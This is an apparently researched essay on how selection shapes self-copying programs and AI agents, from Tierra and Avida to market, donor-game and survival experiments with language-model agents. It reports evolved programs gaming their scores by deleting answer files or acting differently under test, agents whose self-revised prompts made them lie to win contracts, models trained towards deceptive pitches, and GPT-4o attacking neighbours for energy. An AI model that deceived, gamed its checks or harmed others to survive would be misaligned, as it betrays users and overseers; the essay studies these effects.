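Coordination is hardest where competitors are spreading out. According to Shulman, Hanson argued in a 1998 paper that selection among space colonisers could lead them to "burn the cosmic commons". Colonies that devote more of their resources to launching the next wave reach new territory first, so their descendants fill the frontier. Eventually the colonisers devote almost all their resources to speed, leaving very little to make their lives worth living.

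In 2012 Shulman argued that this pressure might hardly favour some values over others. He compared two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at the same time. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible, and the Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy people. The Eudaimonians can race as hard as the Locusts until they have reached the most distant galaxies available, and use the resources to create happy people afterwards. Both goals can therefore lead to the same behaviour during the race, which is an example of instrumental convergence.

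The Eudaimonians' remaining handicap is the instruction to stop and do something worthwhile at the end. Because a self-copying probe would already carry a huge library of navigation and engineering data, Shulman estimates that the extra instruction might slow it by only one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, which would matter far less than variation in the distances between stars.

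Selection has only a limited time to act on that difference, because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach and leaves a finite number to claim. In an endless universe, even so small a difference would eventually decide the race. Burning resources for speed also stops being worthwhile as the unclaimed territory runs out.

The result depends on the size of the handicap. If the Eudaimonians' values slowed them by a millionth, they would end up 10,000 light years behind. A 1% slowdown would leave them 100 million light years behind, which is many times the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda and enough to lose a great many galaxies.

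Hanson accepted much of this in a short reply. He agreed that a patient group that controls a good share of the first frontier can keep a good share of the final resources, but he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is easier than finding it in a human. Another critic objected that mutants within the Eudaimonian wave might gain some advantage by dropping the final instruction, and that settled systems might have to use all their resources for defence. Shulman thought the great distances between stars would help the defenders.

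His argument shows at most that selection among final values could be weak. Selection for patience would still be strong, and a civilisation that wanted to enjoy its resources now would lose ground to both others. Some values also can't be acted on later. An agent that wants happy people to exist eventually can postpone making them, whereas one that refuses to cause suffering has to behave differently during the race. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the harder case in a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, in which he looks for ways good values might be at an inherent disadvantage even after people have learned to build AI systems that share them.

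### Keeping the wrong goals

A singleton that sends out colonies faces the problem of successors again, over distances that make correction slow. Bostrom proposes building every coloniser with a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to give its offspring the same desire. Safety standards would rise with technology, so that the chance of defection approaches zero. Suppose that chance starts at 1% and halves with each generation of colonies. The total risk along any single line of descent then stays below 2%. But if every colony founds two more, the doubling offsets the falling risk, and the expected number of defections stays at 0.01 in every generation. To reduce that number, standards would have to improve faster than the colonies multiply. Bostrom notes that a singleton could also delay settlement until it had the technology to remain stable.

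Even a perfectly stable power might meet competitors it did not create. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post, Hanson objects that in roughly a billion years any power that dominated Earth's civilisation would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations, so nothing would be settled forever. His objection depends on his estimate of how common such aliens are, and even if he is right, a bad regime could last for most of that time.

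The more immediate objection is that the preserved goals could be bad. In a divided world, a state with a ruinous economic system may lose ground to others, which limits the damage. A singleton has no rivals to overtake it. Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?*, compares this to putting all one's eggs in one basket, and his 2004 paper warns of an oppressive regime that is both global and permanent. Shulman gives the same warning about superorganisms. Identical loyal copies could enforce a liberal constitution or watch every citizen on behalf of a dictator. He expects superorganisms to make singletons more likely, which reduces the danger from endless competition but increases the danger from bad rulers.

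In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how valuable the future could be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Forethought's summary of the paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists the mechanisms, which include AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and beings that can modify themselves. MacAskill says he isn't confident that these will happen. His estimate is a personal judgement, but it suggests that values could settle long before any race to the galaxies begins.

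Selection would also continue while agents were trying to end it. The agents able to found a singleton would be those that had already done well in the competition, and Shulman warns that by then their values might be quite inhuman. An agreement to stop at that point would preserve whatever values the competition had produced. He therefore suggests carefully choosing, testing and educating the earliest emulations, so that any superorganisms and singleton that follow start from benevolent minds.

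## Evolution experiments with self-copying programs

Researchers have run natural selection on small computer programs since about 1990, though nobody can yet run it on uploaded minds or interstellar colonies. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built the best-known early system, Tierra. In most evolutionary simulations of the time, the simulator copied the winners according to rules its author had written. Ray (1991) argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that programs had to copy themselves, because only then could selection favour things the simulator's author hadn't thought of.

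### How Tierra works

Tierra is a simulated computer with a single block of memory, called the "soup", that holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies part of the soup and has its own simulated processor. To reproduce, a program reserves a second stretch of memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and splits off the copy, which then gets its own processor.

Programs compete for processor time and memory. The system runs each program in turn for a short time. When memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs from the front of a queue. New programs join at the back, so the oldest are normally deleted first, but a program that makes errors moves forward and tends to be deleted earlier.

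The system is designed to make errors, which create variation among the programs. It flips a random bit somewhere in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions it executes, and it miscopies roughly one of every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. An 80-instruction program therefore makes a copying error in about one copy out of 12 to 31.

Random changes break almost any ordinary program, so Ray designed a language that tolerates them better. It has only 32 instructions, and a program finds a piece of code by its pattern instead of its exact address. For example, a jump followed by the pattern 0001 sends the processor to the nearest place marked 1110. The search can run past the program's own boundary. Programs can't overwrite each other's memory, but they can read and run each other's code.

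### Parasites, hosts and cheaters

Ray started each run with one program, the ancestor, whose 80 instructions did nothing except copy themselves. It executed 839 instructions to make its first copy. After the programs had executed about 400,000 instructions in total, roughly 375 of them filled the soup.

The ancestor measures itself before copying by looking for the patterns that mark its beginning and end. The end marker is 1110 and the marker for its copying code is 1100, so changing one bit can turn the copying-code marker into an end marker. A program with this mutation measures 45 instructions instead of 80 and copies only those. Its offspring has no copying code and can't reproduce alone. But if an ancestor is nearby, the offspring finds the ancestor's copying code, and its processor runs that code to duplicate the 45 instructions. Parasites like this usually appeared within the first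 few million instructions.

The parasites did not harm their hosts directly but competed with them for space. When hosts became scarce, many parasites had none within reach. Their searches failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered.

Hosts 79 instructions long then spread, and at least some of them resisted the parasites. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes placing one 45-instruction parasite between two resistant hosts. It reproduced for a while and then died out, whereas the same parasite could live alongside the ancestor indefinitely. Occasionally a 51-instruction parasite got past the resistance. Ray tested fourteen other variants of that length, and none could get past it.

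Hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction by taking over their processors. When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's copying code, that code kept control of the parasite's processor and replaced its record of what to copy. From then on, the processor made copies of the hyperparasite. One hyperparasite had 80 instructions and differed from the ancestor in 19 of them.

The programs that remained were closely related, and some began to cooperate. The cooperators had 61 instructions and could reproduce only next to a similar program, because each relied on its neighbour to return its processor to the right place. Cheaters with 27 instructions then settled between the cooperators and captured the processors as they passed. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

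Lehman, Clune and colleagues report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) that Ray had expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing. He had not programmed any of the exploitation, but he had allowed programs to run each other's code, and he studied these ecologies in detail only under settings that favoured short programs. Leaving out the copying code is an obvious way to make a program shorter. Tierra is good evidence that exploitation can evolve without minds, motives or anyone wanting it, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen under different rules.

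More kinds of program survived when a parasite was present. Ray ran host programs of 20 sizes together for 30 million instructions, and eight sizes survived. When he repeated the run with one kind of parasite added, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite.

Tierra's programs also became more efficient. The shortest self-copier had 22 instructions and reproduced in 146 steps, while the ancestor needed 5.75 times as many steps. In other runs, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions. In one very long run, a program evolved that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, a technique that human programmers also use. These changes only made the programs better at copying themselves and did no useful work for Ray.

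No Tierra program has a model of its rivals. Hosts became resistant through chance mutations, and many lost out to parasites before that happened. An agent that could foresee an attack might change its defences before losing anything, and an attacker with foresight could look for the weakest host. The pace of Tierra's arms race is therefore a poor guide to how fast one between such agents would go.

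### Avida and the evolution of complex functions

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created a successor, Avida, at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that Avida programs copy themselves and earn extra processor time by doing calculations that the researchers specify. Programs with more processor time copy themselves faster. The researchers therefore determine part of what makes a program successful, and the rest depends on competition among the programs.

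*The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* describes a default experiment on a grid of 60 by 60 cells, with room for 3,600 programs. Each new copy goes into a random neighbouring cell and replaces any program already there. The run lasts about 10,000 generations.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how selection could produce a complex feature that is useful only when complete, which was one of Darwin's problems. They examined how selection for simpler functions could lead to EQU, the hardest function in their experiment, which checks whether two 32-bit numbers are equal.

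EQU evolved in about half of the populations, according to Lehman and colleagues. Each of these populations evolved it differently, in versions that used from 17 to 43 instructions. Some of the mutations on the way to EQU were harmful when they first appeared, and two halved the program's fitness. A less fit program can still leave a few copies before faster ones crowd it out, and in these cases a later mutation completed the function. This gives some experimental support to Harris's point that a worse design may be a necessary step towards a better one.

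The result also shows how hard it is to forecast what selection will produce. The researchers knew exactly which functions Avida rewarded, but they could not have predicted which populations would evolve EQU or how. AI developers know much less about what their markets reward.

Another finding in the collection bears on whether a population can stop its own evolution. Researchers let the mutation rate evolve, expecting it to settle at a useful level, and selection turned mutation off altogether. Most mutations do harm, so lines that mutate less do better in the short run. The populations then lost the ability to adapt. They had arrived blindly at something like Harris's locked copies, with no settled goals to protect. (The effect disappears when selection doesn't focus on short-term gains.)

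### Scores that missed their purpose

In much of this field, a researcher writes a scoring rule and breeds whatever scores highest, which makes it a breeder scenario. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories of surprising results and published 32 of them. The table lists some in which it was easier to score well than to do what the researcher intended.

| Purpose | What the score measured | What evolved |
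|---|---|---|
| Creatures that walk or crawl | Average speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, stiff bodies that fell over |
| Creatures that jump | Greatest height of the centre of gravity | Some tall towers that never moved |
| The same, after a correction | Height reached by the block that started lowest | A heavy head on a long pole, which toppled and threw its foot into the air |
| Repair of a faulty sorting program | Whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
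| Repair of other faulty programs | Closeness to correct answers stored in files | A program that deleted the files |
| Networks that learn which food is poisonous | Correct choices about what to eat | Networks that ignored the food and ate every other item, because food and poison alternated |
| Gentle braking of a landing aircraft | Low force on the aircraft and pilot | A force so large that the computer recorded it as zero |

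After the files disappeared, every program in the population got a perfect score, including programs that had nothing to do with deleting them. Fitness no longer varied, so the selection term in the Price equation fell to zero. The automated tests that Harris recommends could fail in the same way.

The collection can't show how common such failures are, because its editors asked for surprises. But they say a gap between the intended and actual target is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers.

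In the program-repair experiments, researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the score or forbidding certain tricks. Both sides of the domestication dispute could cite this, because breeders repeatedly asked for the wrong thing but also noticed and corrected it. Their mistakes were usually easy to notice, since anyone who watched a video could see that a creature was falling over. But some programs in the collection evolved to behave differently when researchers tested them, although they had no understanding of what a test was, and watching the test results would not have exposed them.

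### Robots that share food

The strongest experiment on cooperation used simulated robots. The biologist W. D. Hamilton stated the condition for kin selection in a short rule. A helpful act spreads if

rb − c > 0

where *c* is the helper's loss of fitness, *b* is the recipients' gain, and *r* is how closely they are related. If sharing food takes 1 unit from the giver and provides 4 to others, it should spread when *r* is above 0.25.

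Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule with groups of eight small wheeled robots that pushed food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the reward or give it up, in which case the other seven divided a separate reward equally. A neural network with 33 inherited connection strengths determined how each robot moved and whether it shared.

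The researchers varied relatedness by putting clones in the same group. Eight clones gave a relatedness of 1, seven clones and one unrelated robot gave about 0.75, and eight randomly chosen robots gave 0. They tested five levels of relatedness with each of five cost-to-benefit ratios. For each combination, they ran 20 populations of 200 groups for 500 generations. The robots began with random behaviour.

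Sharing became common whenever relatedness exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit, and rare whenever it was lower. When the two were equal, robots still shared about half of their food, as at the start, and the populations diverged by chance. Hamilton's rule held even though many mutations had large effects or interacted with each other, which the usual derivations assume does not happen.

When the robots were unrelated, almost no sharing evolved, even when sharing gave the others 100 times what it took from the giver. This case is the most relevant to machines and people. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a similar pattern in pairs of robots that couldn't remember the past. Helping became common between clones in ten simulations, while unrelated robots in another ten helped each other less than they would have by accident.

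This supports Hendrycks's view that kin selection could make AI systems altruistic towards their own copies without making them kind to people. The experiments didn't test the other routes to kindness. Waibel and his colleagues designed robots that couldn't remember past partners, so no robot could repay a favour. Nobody made extra copies of the generous robots either, as a breeder might or as people do in Lo and Zhao's model.

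Helping can also evolve when the helper gains from it. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes robots that evolved to work together to push tokens when every token in their arena was too heavy for one robot. When the researchers added light tokens that a robot could push alone, unrelated robots concentrated on those. Related robots still cooperated on the heavy ones, even though this somewhat reduced their own fitness.

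Communication evolved in a similar way in experiments by Mitri and others, which Lehman and colleagues retell. The robots could switch on a blue light, and under conditions that favoured altruism they evolved to light up when they found food. In some competitive runs, where robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, their rivals evolved to light up beside poison. In others, robots lit up at food but drove behind it, which hid the light. These robots had no idea that other robots could hold beliefs, though an observer might call their behaviour lying and concealment. An agent that understood that others have beliefs could invent a false signal for a new situation without generations of selection.

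Cooperation can also last for a reason unrelated to its benefits. In the simulator Aevol, programs evolved to release a substance that helped their neighbours, and researchers then made producing it a greater handicap to reproduction. Most populations soon stopped. Some kept producing it every time the researchers repeated the experiment, often because the genes for it overlapped with genes the programs needed to live, so a mutation that removed one would damage the other. Helpfulness in an AI system might last in the same way if it were hard to separate from abilities that customers pay for, but the Aevol experiments don't show whether it is.

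### Early warnings

Ray contained his programs by designing them to run only on Tierra's simulated computer. A real computer treats them as data, so they can no more spread than a text file can. He warned that evolving programs written for real machines might become viruses that are hard to eradicate because they keep changing. This containment also limits the experiments as evidence, because Tierra's programs never faced a defender who could study them and change the rules.

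In *Artificial Life* (1991), the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin predicted that artificial organisms would evolve extremely fast and could affect humanity and the biosphere more than the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons had. They thought the result might be "the ugliest terrestrial disaster" or humanity's most beautiful creation, and urged people to start shaping it at once.

Ray thought the fragility of ordinary machine code made existing viruses and worms unlikely ever to evolve, which he found reassuring. But this fragility protects only against random changes, so it would matter far less for software that can rewrite its own code on purpose, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

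## Selection experiments with language-model agents

Developers usually give a language-model agent a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain English that the model reads before every task. An agent can inherit this prompt, which tolerates changes much better than the machine code that Ray thought too fragile to evolve. If someone rewords a sentence, the agent nearly always still works, though it may behave a little differently. Prompts are also easy to copy, so they suit an evolution experiment well.

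### A market with twenty agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest experiment of this kind. Each market had twenty agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The accuracy market fined an agent 500 for each wrong answer but did not penalize length. In the token market, mistakes carried no fine, but agents were charged one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. The researchers' software removed any agent whose balance fell below zero, then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt "with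 variation" for a new agent.

Agents in both markets tended to lose money at first. In the accuracy market, an agent has to get 80% of its answers right to break even. One that gets 37% right loses an average of 215 units a round and goes bankrupt in about the fifth round. In the token market, an agent has to keep its answers to 100 tokens to break even, and one that writes 309 tokens per answer loses 209 units a round.

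The researchers also ran a neutral condition without money. Each round, the software removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
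| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents' prompts didn't mention payments or bankruptcy. The agents also got no feedback on their answers and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't have planned for the market or learned from it. The model that rewrote the prompts wasn't given the rules either. The populations still adapted, because wordy agents went bankrupt in the token market and the software copied terse ones, much as fast-copying RNA came to fill Spiegelman's test tubes.

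Late in the accuracy market, the software was copying prompts with instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. In the token market, one prompt described the agent as "a silent calculator" and another included the sentence "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-market runs, all twenty final agents descended from a single founder, which didn't happen in any neutral run. These agents still averaged 160 tokens in the last round, a length at which they lost 60 units a round, so a longer run would probably have made them even terser.

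### What the neutral condition adds

Selection doesn't account for the whole rise from 37% to 94%, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where survival was random. Claude may tend to write longer and more careful prompts when asked to vary one. In the Price equation, random survival makes the selection term zero on average, so a steady change in the neutral condition has to come from the transmission term.

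The neutral rise wasn't statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests. Its unadjusted p-value was 0.039, meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 4% of the time. The researchers ran twelve tests, which made a false alarm more likely, and adjusting for this raised the p-value to 0.117. With only ten runs, this is weak evidence that no bias exists, and Pilgrim and colleagues don't claim to have ruled one out.

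Comparing the final rounds is safer. Agents in the accuracy market finished at 94%, compared with 67% in the neutral condition, and this difference passed the adjusted test (p = 0.041). Their answers were also longer, but that difference did not pass, so selection may not explain it. The token market provides much stronger evidence, because selection made its agents' answers much shorter and worse even though rewriting seems to have pushed them towards longer and better ones.

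(The neutral runs involved more rewriting than the accuracy runs, 680 agents in all against 386. If each rewrite adds a little bias, the neutral condition probably overstates how much of the accuracy market's gain came from rewriting.)

### Why accuracy fell when no one priced it

Length and accuracy are correlated traits, so selection on one also changes the other. Language models do long calculations more reliably when they write out the steps. The researchers had also switched off the model's extended thinking, so an agent that wrote almost nothing had to guess. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and length had a correlation of 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral condition alone, so selection didn't create it.

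The Price equation shows how this works. Suppose that fitness depends only on an answer's length, T, and falls in a straight line as T rises, so that w = a − bT. The selection term for length is then

Cov(w, T) = −b σ_T²

and the selection term for accuracy, A, is

Cov(w, A) = −b Cov(T, A) = −b r σ_T σ_A

Here σ_T and σ_A are the standard deviations of the two traits, and r is the correlation between them. Dividing each term by the standard deviation of its own trait leaves −bσ_T for length and −brσ_T for accuracy, so accuracy moves r times as far as length, measured in standard deviations. If selection shortens answers by one standard deviation and r is 0.82, accuracy falls by 0.82 standard deviations, even though accuracy isn't in the fitness rule. Bankruptcy isn't a linear rule, so this is only a guide to what happened in the market.

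The correlation is specific to the model and the task, and could differ elsewhere. With a calculator, an agent could be both terse and right, and penalizing token use would probably do little harm. But nobody has a list of the traits that go together in a language model. Pilgrim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained to write insecure code then misbehaved in unrelated ways, which few people would have guessed.

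They also compare the terse agents to the selfish systems that Hendrycks describes. The comparison is fair in the biological sense of "selfish", since the agents spread by collecting payment for useless answers, but their selfishness is very mild. In the accuracy market, where buyers fined mistakes, the same procedure produced careful agents instead, as Cowen and Boudry would expect.

Real buyers usually care about both price and quality, and the researchers didn't test a market that charged for both. Their averages allow a rough guess. Suppose that a careful agent writes 443 tokens and is wrong 6% of the time, while a terse one writes 160 and is wrong 90% of the time. If tokens cost one unit each and the fine is F, the careful agent is more profitable when

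443 + 0.06F < 160 + 0.90F

which requires F to be above about 337. With the experiment's fine of 500, buyers would have to check about two answers in three. Checking that often is easy for arithmetic and much harder for legal advice.

The experiment has other limits. One model did all the answering and rewriting, and the researchers used a pilot to choose some parameters, including the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. The result shows that such evolution can happen quickly, but not how often it happens under untuned rules.

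### Generosity over ten generations

The agents in that market never dealt with one another. Two years earlier, in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had studied agents that could help each other or refuse. They used a donor game with twelve agents, each starting with 10 units. In every round the agents are paired, and one agent in each pair decides how much of its holdings to give to the other, which receives double that amount. Everyone becomes richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping its own units and accepting other agents' gifts.

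No two agents met twice, so a recipient could never repay a donor directly, and donors could benefit from generosity only through reputation. Before deciding, a donor saw what share the recipient had given away in the previous round. It also saw what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back.

After twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents went on to the next generation. Six new agents replaced the rest, and each wrote its strategy after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. Vallinder and Hughes ran this ten-generation process five times with each of three models, all now well out of date.

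Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, those of Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those of GPT-4o became less generous. In each model's best run, the average share that agents gave away rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. A sample Claude agent from the first generation opened by giving 40%, and one from the tenth opened with 62%. Among sample GPT-4o agents, the opening gift fell from 20% to 6%.

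Even Claude succeeded in only three runs out of five. First-generation agents gave away between 50% and 54% on average in the three successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population that starts below some threshold of generosity will stay stingy. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but if there is one, small chance differences at the start could decide how a whole population turns out.

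In another version, donors could also punish recipients by giving up some of their own resources to take away twice as much. Claude agents did so in only 0.06% of encounters, yet their populations grew richer than they had without this option. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters, which made their populations considerably poorer.

It isn't clear how much of the change in cooperation was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Cooperation could therefore have risen or fallen because of how each model rewrites advice, even if survival had been random. Vallinder and Hughes say that their data can't exclude this possibility. A neutral condition like the one in the arithmetic market would have helped separate this effect from selection.

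There is also some sign of selection. In six generations of Claude's best run, survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out, compared with two generations for GPT-4o. But selection operated at the same time as biased rewriting and deliberate planning. Every agent knew that its goal was to finish rich and that the best half would survive, so it could work out a strategy.

### Newer models and larger groups

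The closest thing to a repeat with newer models uses a different game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, used three styles of prompt to ask four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

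Twelve agents then played 1,000-round matches, and the attitudes of higher-earning agents tended to spread until one attitude had taken over the whole population. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated this 500 times for each combination of model, prompt style and starting conditions. If attitude made no difference to success, the proportion of runs in which each attitude took over would match its starting share of the population. The table compares that benchmark with the results for aggression, averaged over the twelve combinations of model and prompt. In the noisy games, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite.

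| Starting population | Noise | Aggression wins by luck alone | Aggression won, on average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | None | 33% | 12.9% | 2–27% |
| Equal thirds | 10% | 33% | 28.8% | 14–40% |
| Two thirds aggressive | None | 67% | 41.8% | 12–65% |
| Two thirds aggressive | 10% | 67% | 64.5% | 52–77% |

Selection clearly worked against aggression when moves were reliable. When moves were noisy and most agents were aggressive, it hardly did, and aggression won about as often as expected from the number of aggressive agents alone. Cooperative strategies protect themselves by answering defection with defection, so an accidental defection can presumably set off retaliation that neither side intended.

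When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and revised its own strategies, the aggressive ones went from earning 61% as much as the cooperative ones to 91%. Cooperation therefore seems to do better in these games partly because models are bad at aggression. Zúñiga Bolívar also found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of the four models, although GPT-4o had done worst in the donor game. The games differ too much for a clean comparison, but a model's ranking in 2024 is evidently a poor guide to how its successors will rank.

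No new strategies arose once the matches began, so this experiment tests only selection among ready-made attitudes. The same is true of a larger simulation by Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three group games, with either a selfish or a collective attitude. They then simulated 512 users who compared results in pairs and tended to copy the other user's model and attitude if that user had earned more. In larger groups, the users ended up mostly with selfish assistants, and everyone was worse off.

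One of the games shows why group size matters. Each player can keep one unit or put it into a shared pot, which is doubled and divided equally among all players. Each player ends with 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. In a group of four, a contributor gets back 2/4 of its unit, losing 0.5 by contributing. In a group of 64, it gets back 2/64 and loses 0.97. Contributing only while others do can protect a small group from free-riders, since one free-rider in a group of four is a quarter of the players. In a group of 64, one free-rider barely changes the number of contributors that the other players see.

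Boudry argues that a single selfish type is less likely when there are many breeders with different tastes. These simulated users started with different preferences, but they all wanted a higher payoff, and their separate choices produced a population of assistants that served them badly. This shows that having many breeders is no protection when they share a motive, but it doesn't refute Boudry, because the researchers assumed the shared motive.

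### Competition that works through learning

Competition can also change a model without any selection among agents. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social-media post from the same source material, and twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

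The table shows how often GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found problems in the models' messages before and after text-feedback training.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
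| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Nine of the ten rates went up, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not specify the material. Human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

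The relative increases sound more dramatic than the rates. Social-media disinformation from Qwen rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, while for Llama it fell by 28.9%. The abstract also sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. After text-feedback training, Qwen's sales pitches won about 50.5% of contests instead of 50%, although misrepresentation rose by two fifths. The link between winning and misleading is therefore real in most cases, but looser than the paper's title suggests.

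This training resembles selection because it keeps the messages that win and discards the others, but it changes the weights of one model. No model displaced another or left more copies, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from an audience.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rewrite their own instructions. Two agents bid for a contract, and each has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only what the bidders say, and an auditor, who sees the profiles and counts the falsehoods. After one session, an agent reflects on what happened and revises its instructions. The researchers tested six models in 50 scenarios.

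When the instructions didn't mention deception, win rates ranged from 2% to 10% before the revision and from 20% to 48% after it. The share of an agent's turns that contained a falsehood also rose for every model, by 12 to 20 percentage points. For GPT-5, the win rate rose from 6% to 48% and the share of deceptive turns from 64% to 78%. Deception was already common before the revision, when between 84% and 94% of sessions contained at least one falsehood. The extra falsehoods may not have been what won the contracts, since a revised agent may also have argued better.

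Ying and colleagues tried to separate the two by steering some agents towards honesty when they revised their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every bid. However, the auditor counted more than five deceptive claims per session from Gemini and from Kimi K2 in this setting, compared with about 3.7 after unguided revision. Because these agents were still making so many false claims, their results are weak evidence about whether honesty helps agents win bids. Deceptive instructions did transfer better to nine scenarios that the agents hadn't seen. Gemini and Qwen won every contract with the deceptive instructions, while Qwen won 67% with instructions revised for honesty.

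They describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which rare alternatives can't displace once most of a population uses it. Their experiment can't establish this, because it shows only individual agents learning. Each agent revised its instructions once, and no agent's instructions spread to others. If someone copied the revised prompts into new agents, the process would resemble what Lo and Zhao call Lamarckian evolution, and it might move quickly.

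### Survival behaviour without selection

Some experiments look Darwinian because their agents are born, compete for food and die. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents on a 30 by 30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation of societies that live off a scattered resource. Moving takes 2 units of energy and staying put takes 1. Agents can collect energy, share it, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

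In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash each did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone that would soon kill them. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always went when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went every time.

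Masumori and Ikegami attribute the agents' behavior to survival instincts learned from the human writing in their training data. But an agent could hesitate in the poison test without such an instinct, because it can't bring back the treasure if it dies. Omohundro's chess robot would similarly hesitate because it can't win at chess if it is destroyed.

The attacks are more striking, but GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt included the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game". The researchers take this to suggest that the earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct rather than game-playing. The drop fits role-play at least as well, meaning that the model continues whatever kind of story the prompt seems to begin. The standing prompt included language about dying and killing, and the researchers asked each agent for its "thoughts and feelings" in a separate message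 that gave its current state. Together, these encourage a certain kind of story, although replacing "kill" with milder words produced similar results. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time with or without the extra sentence, so the explanation may differ between models.

The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, and the reported spreads also fit six trials per setting. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks in six trials to one in six. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time.

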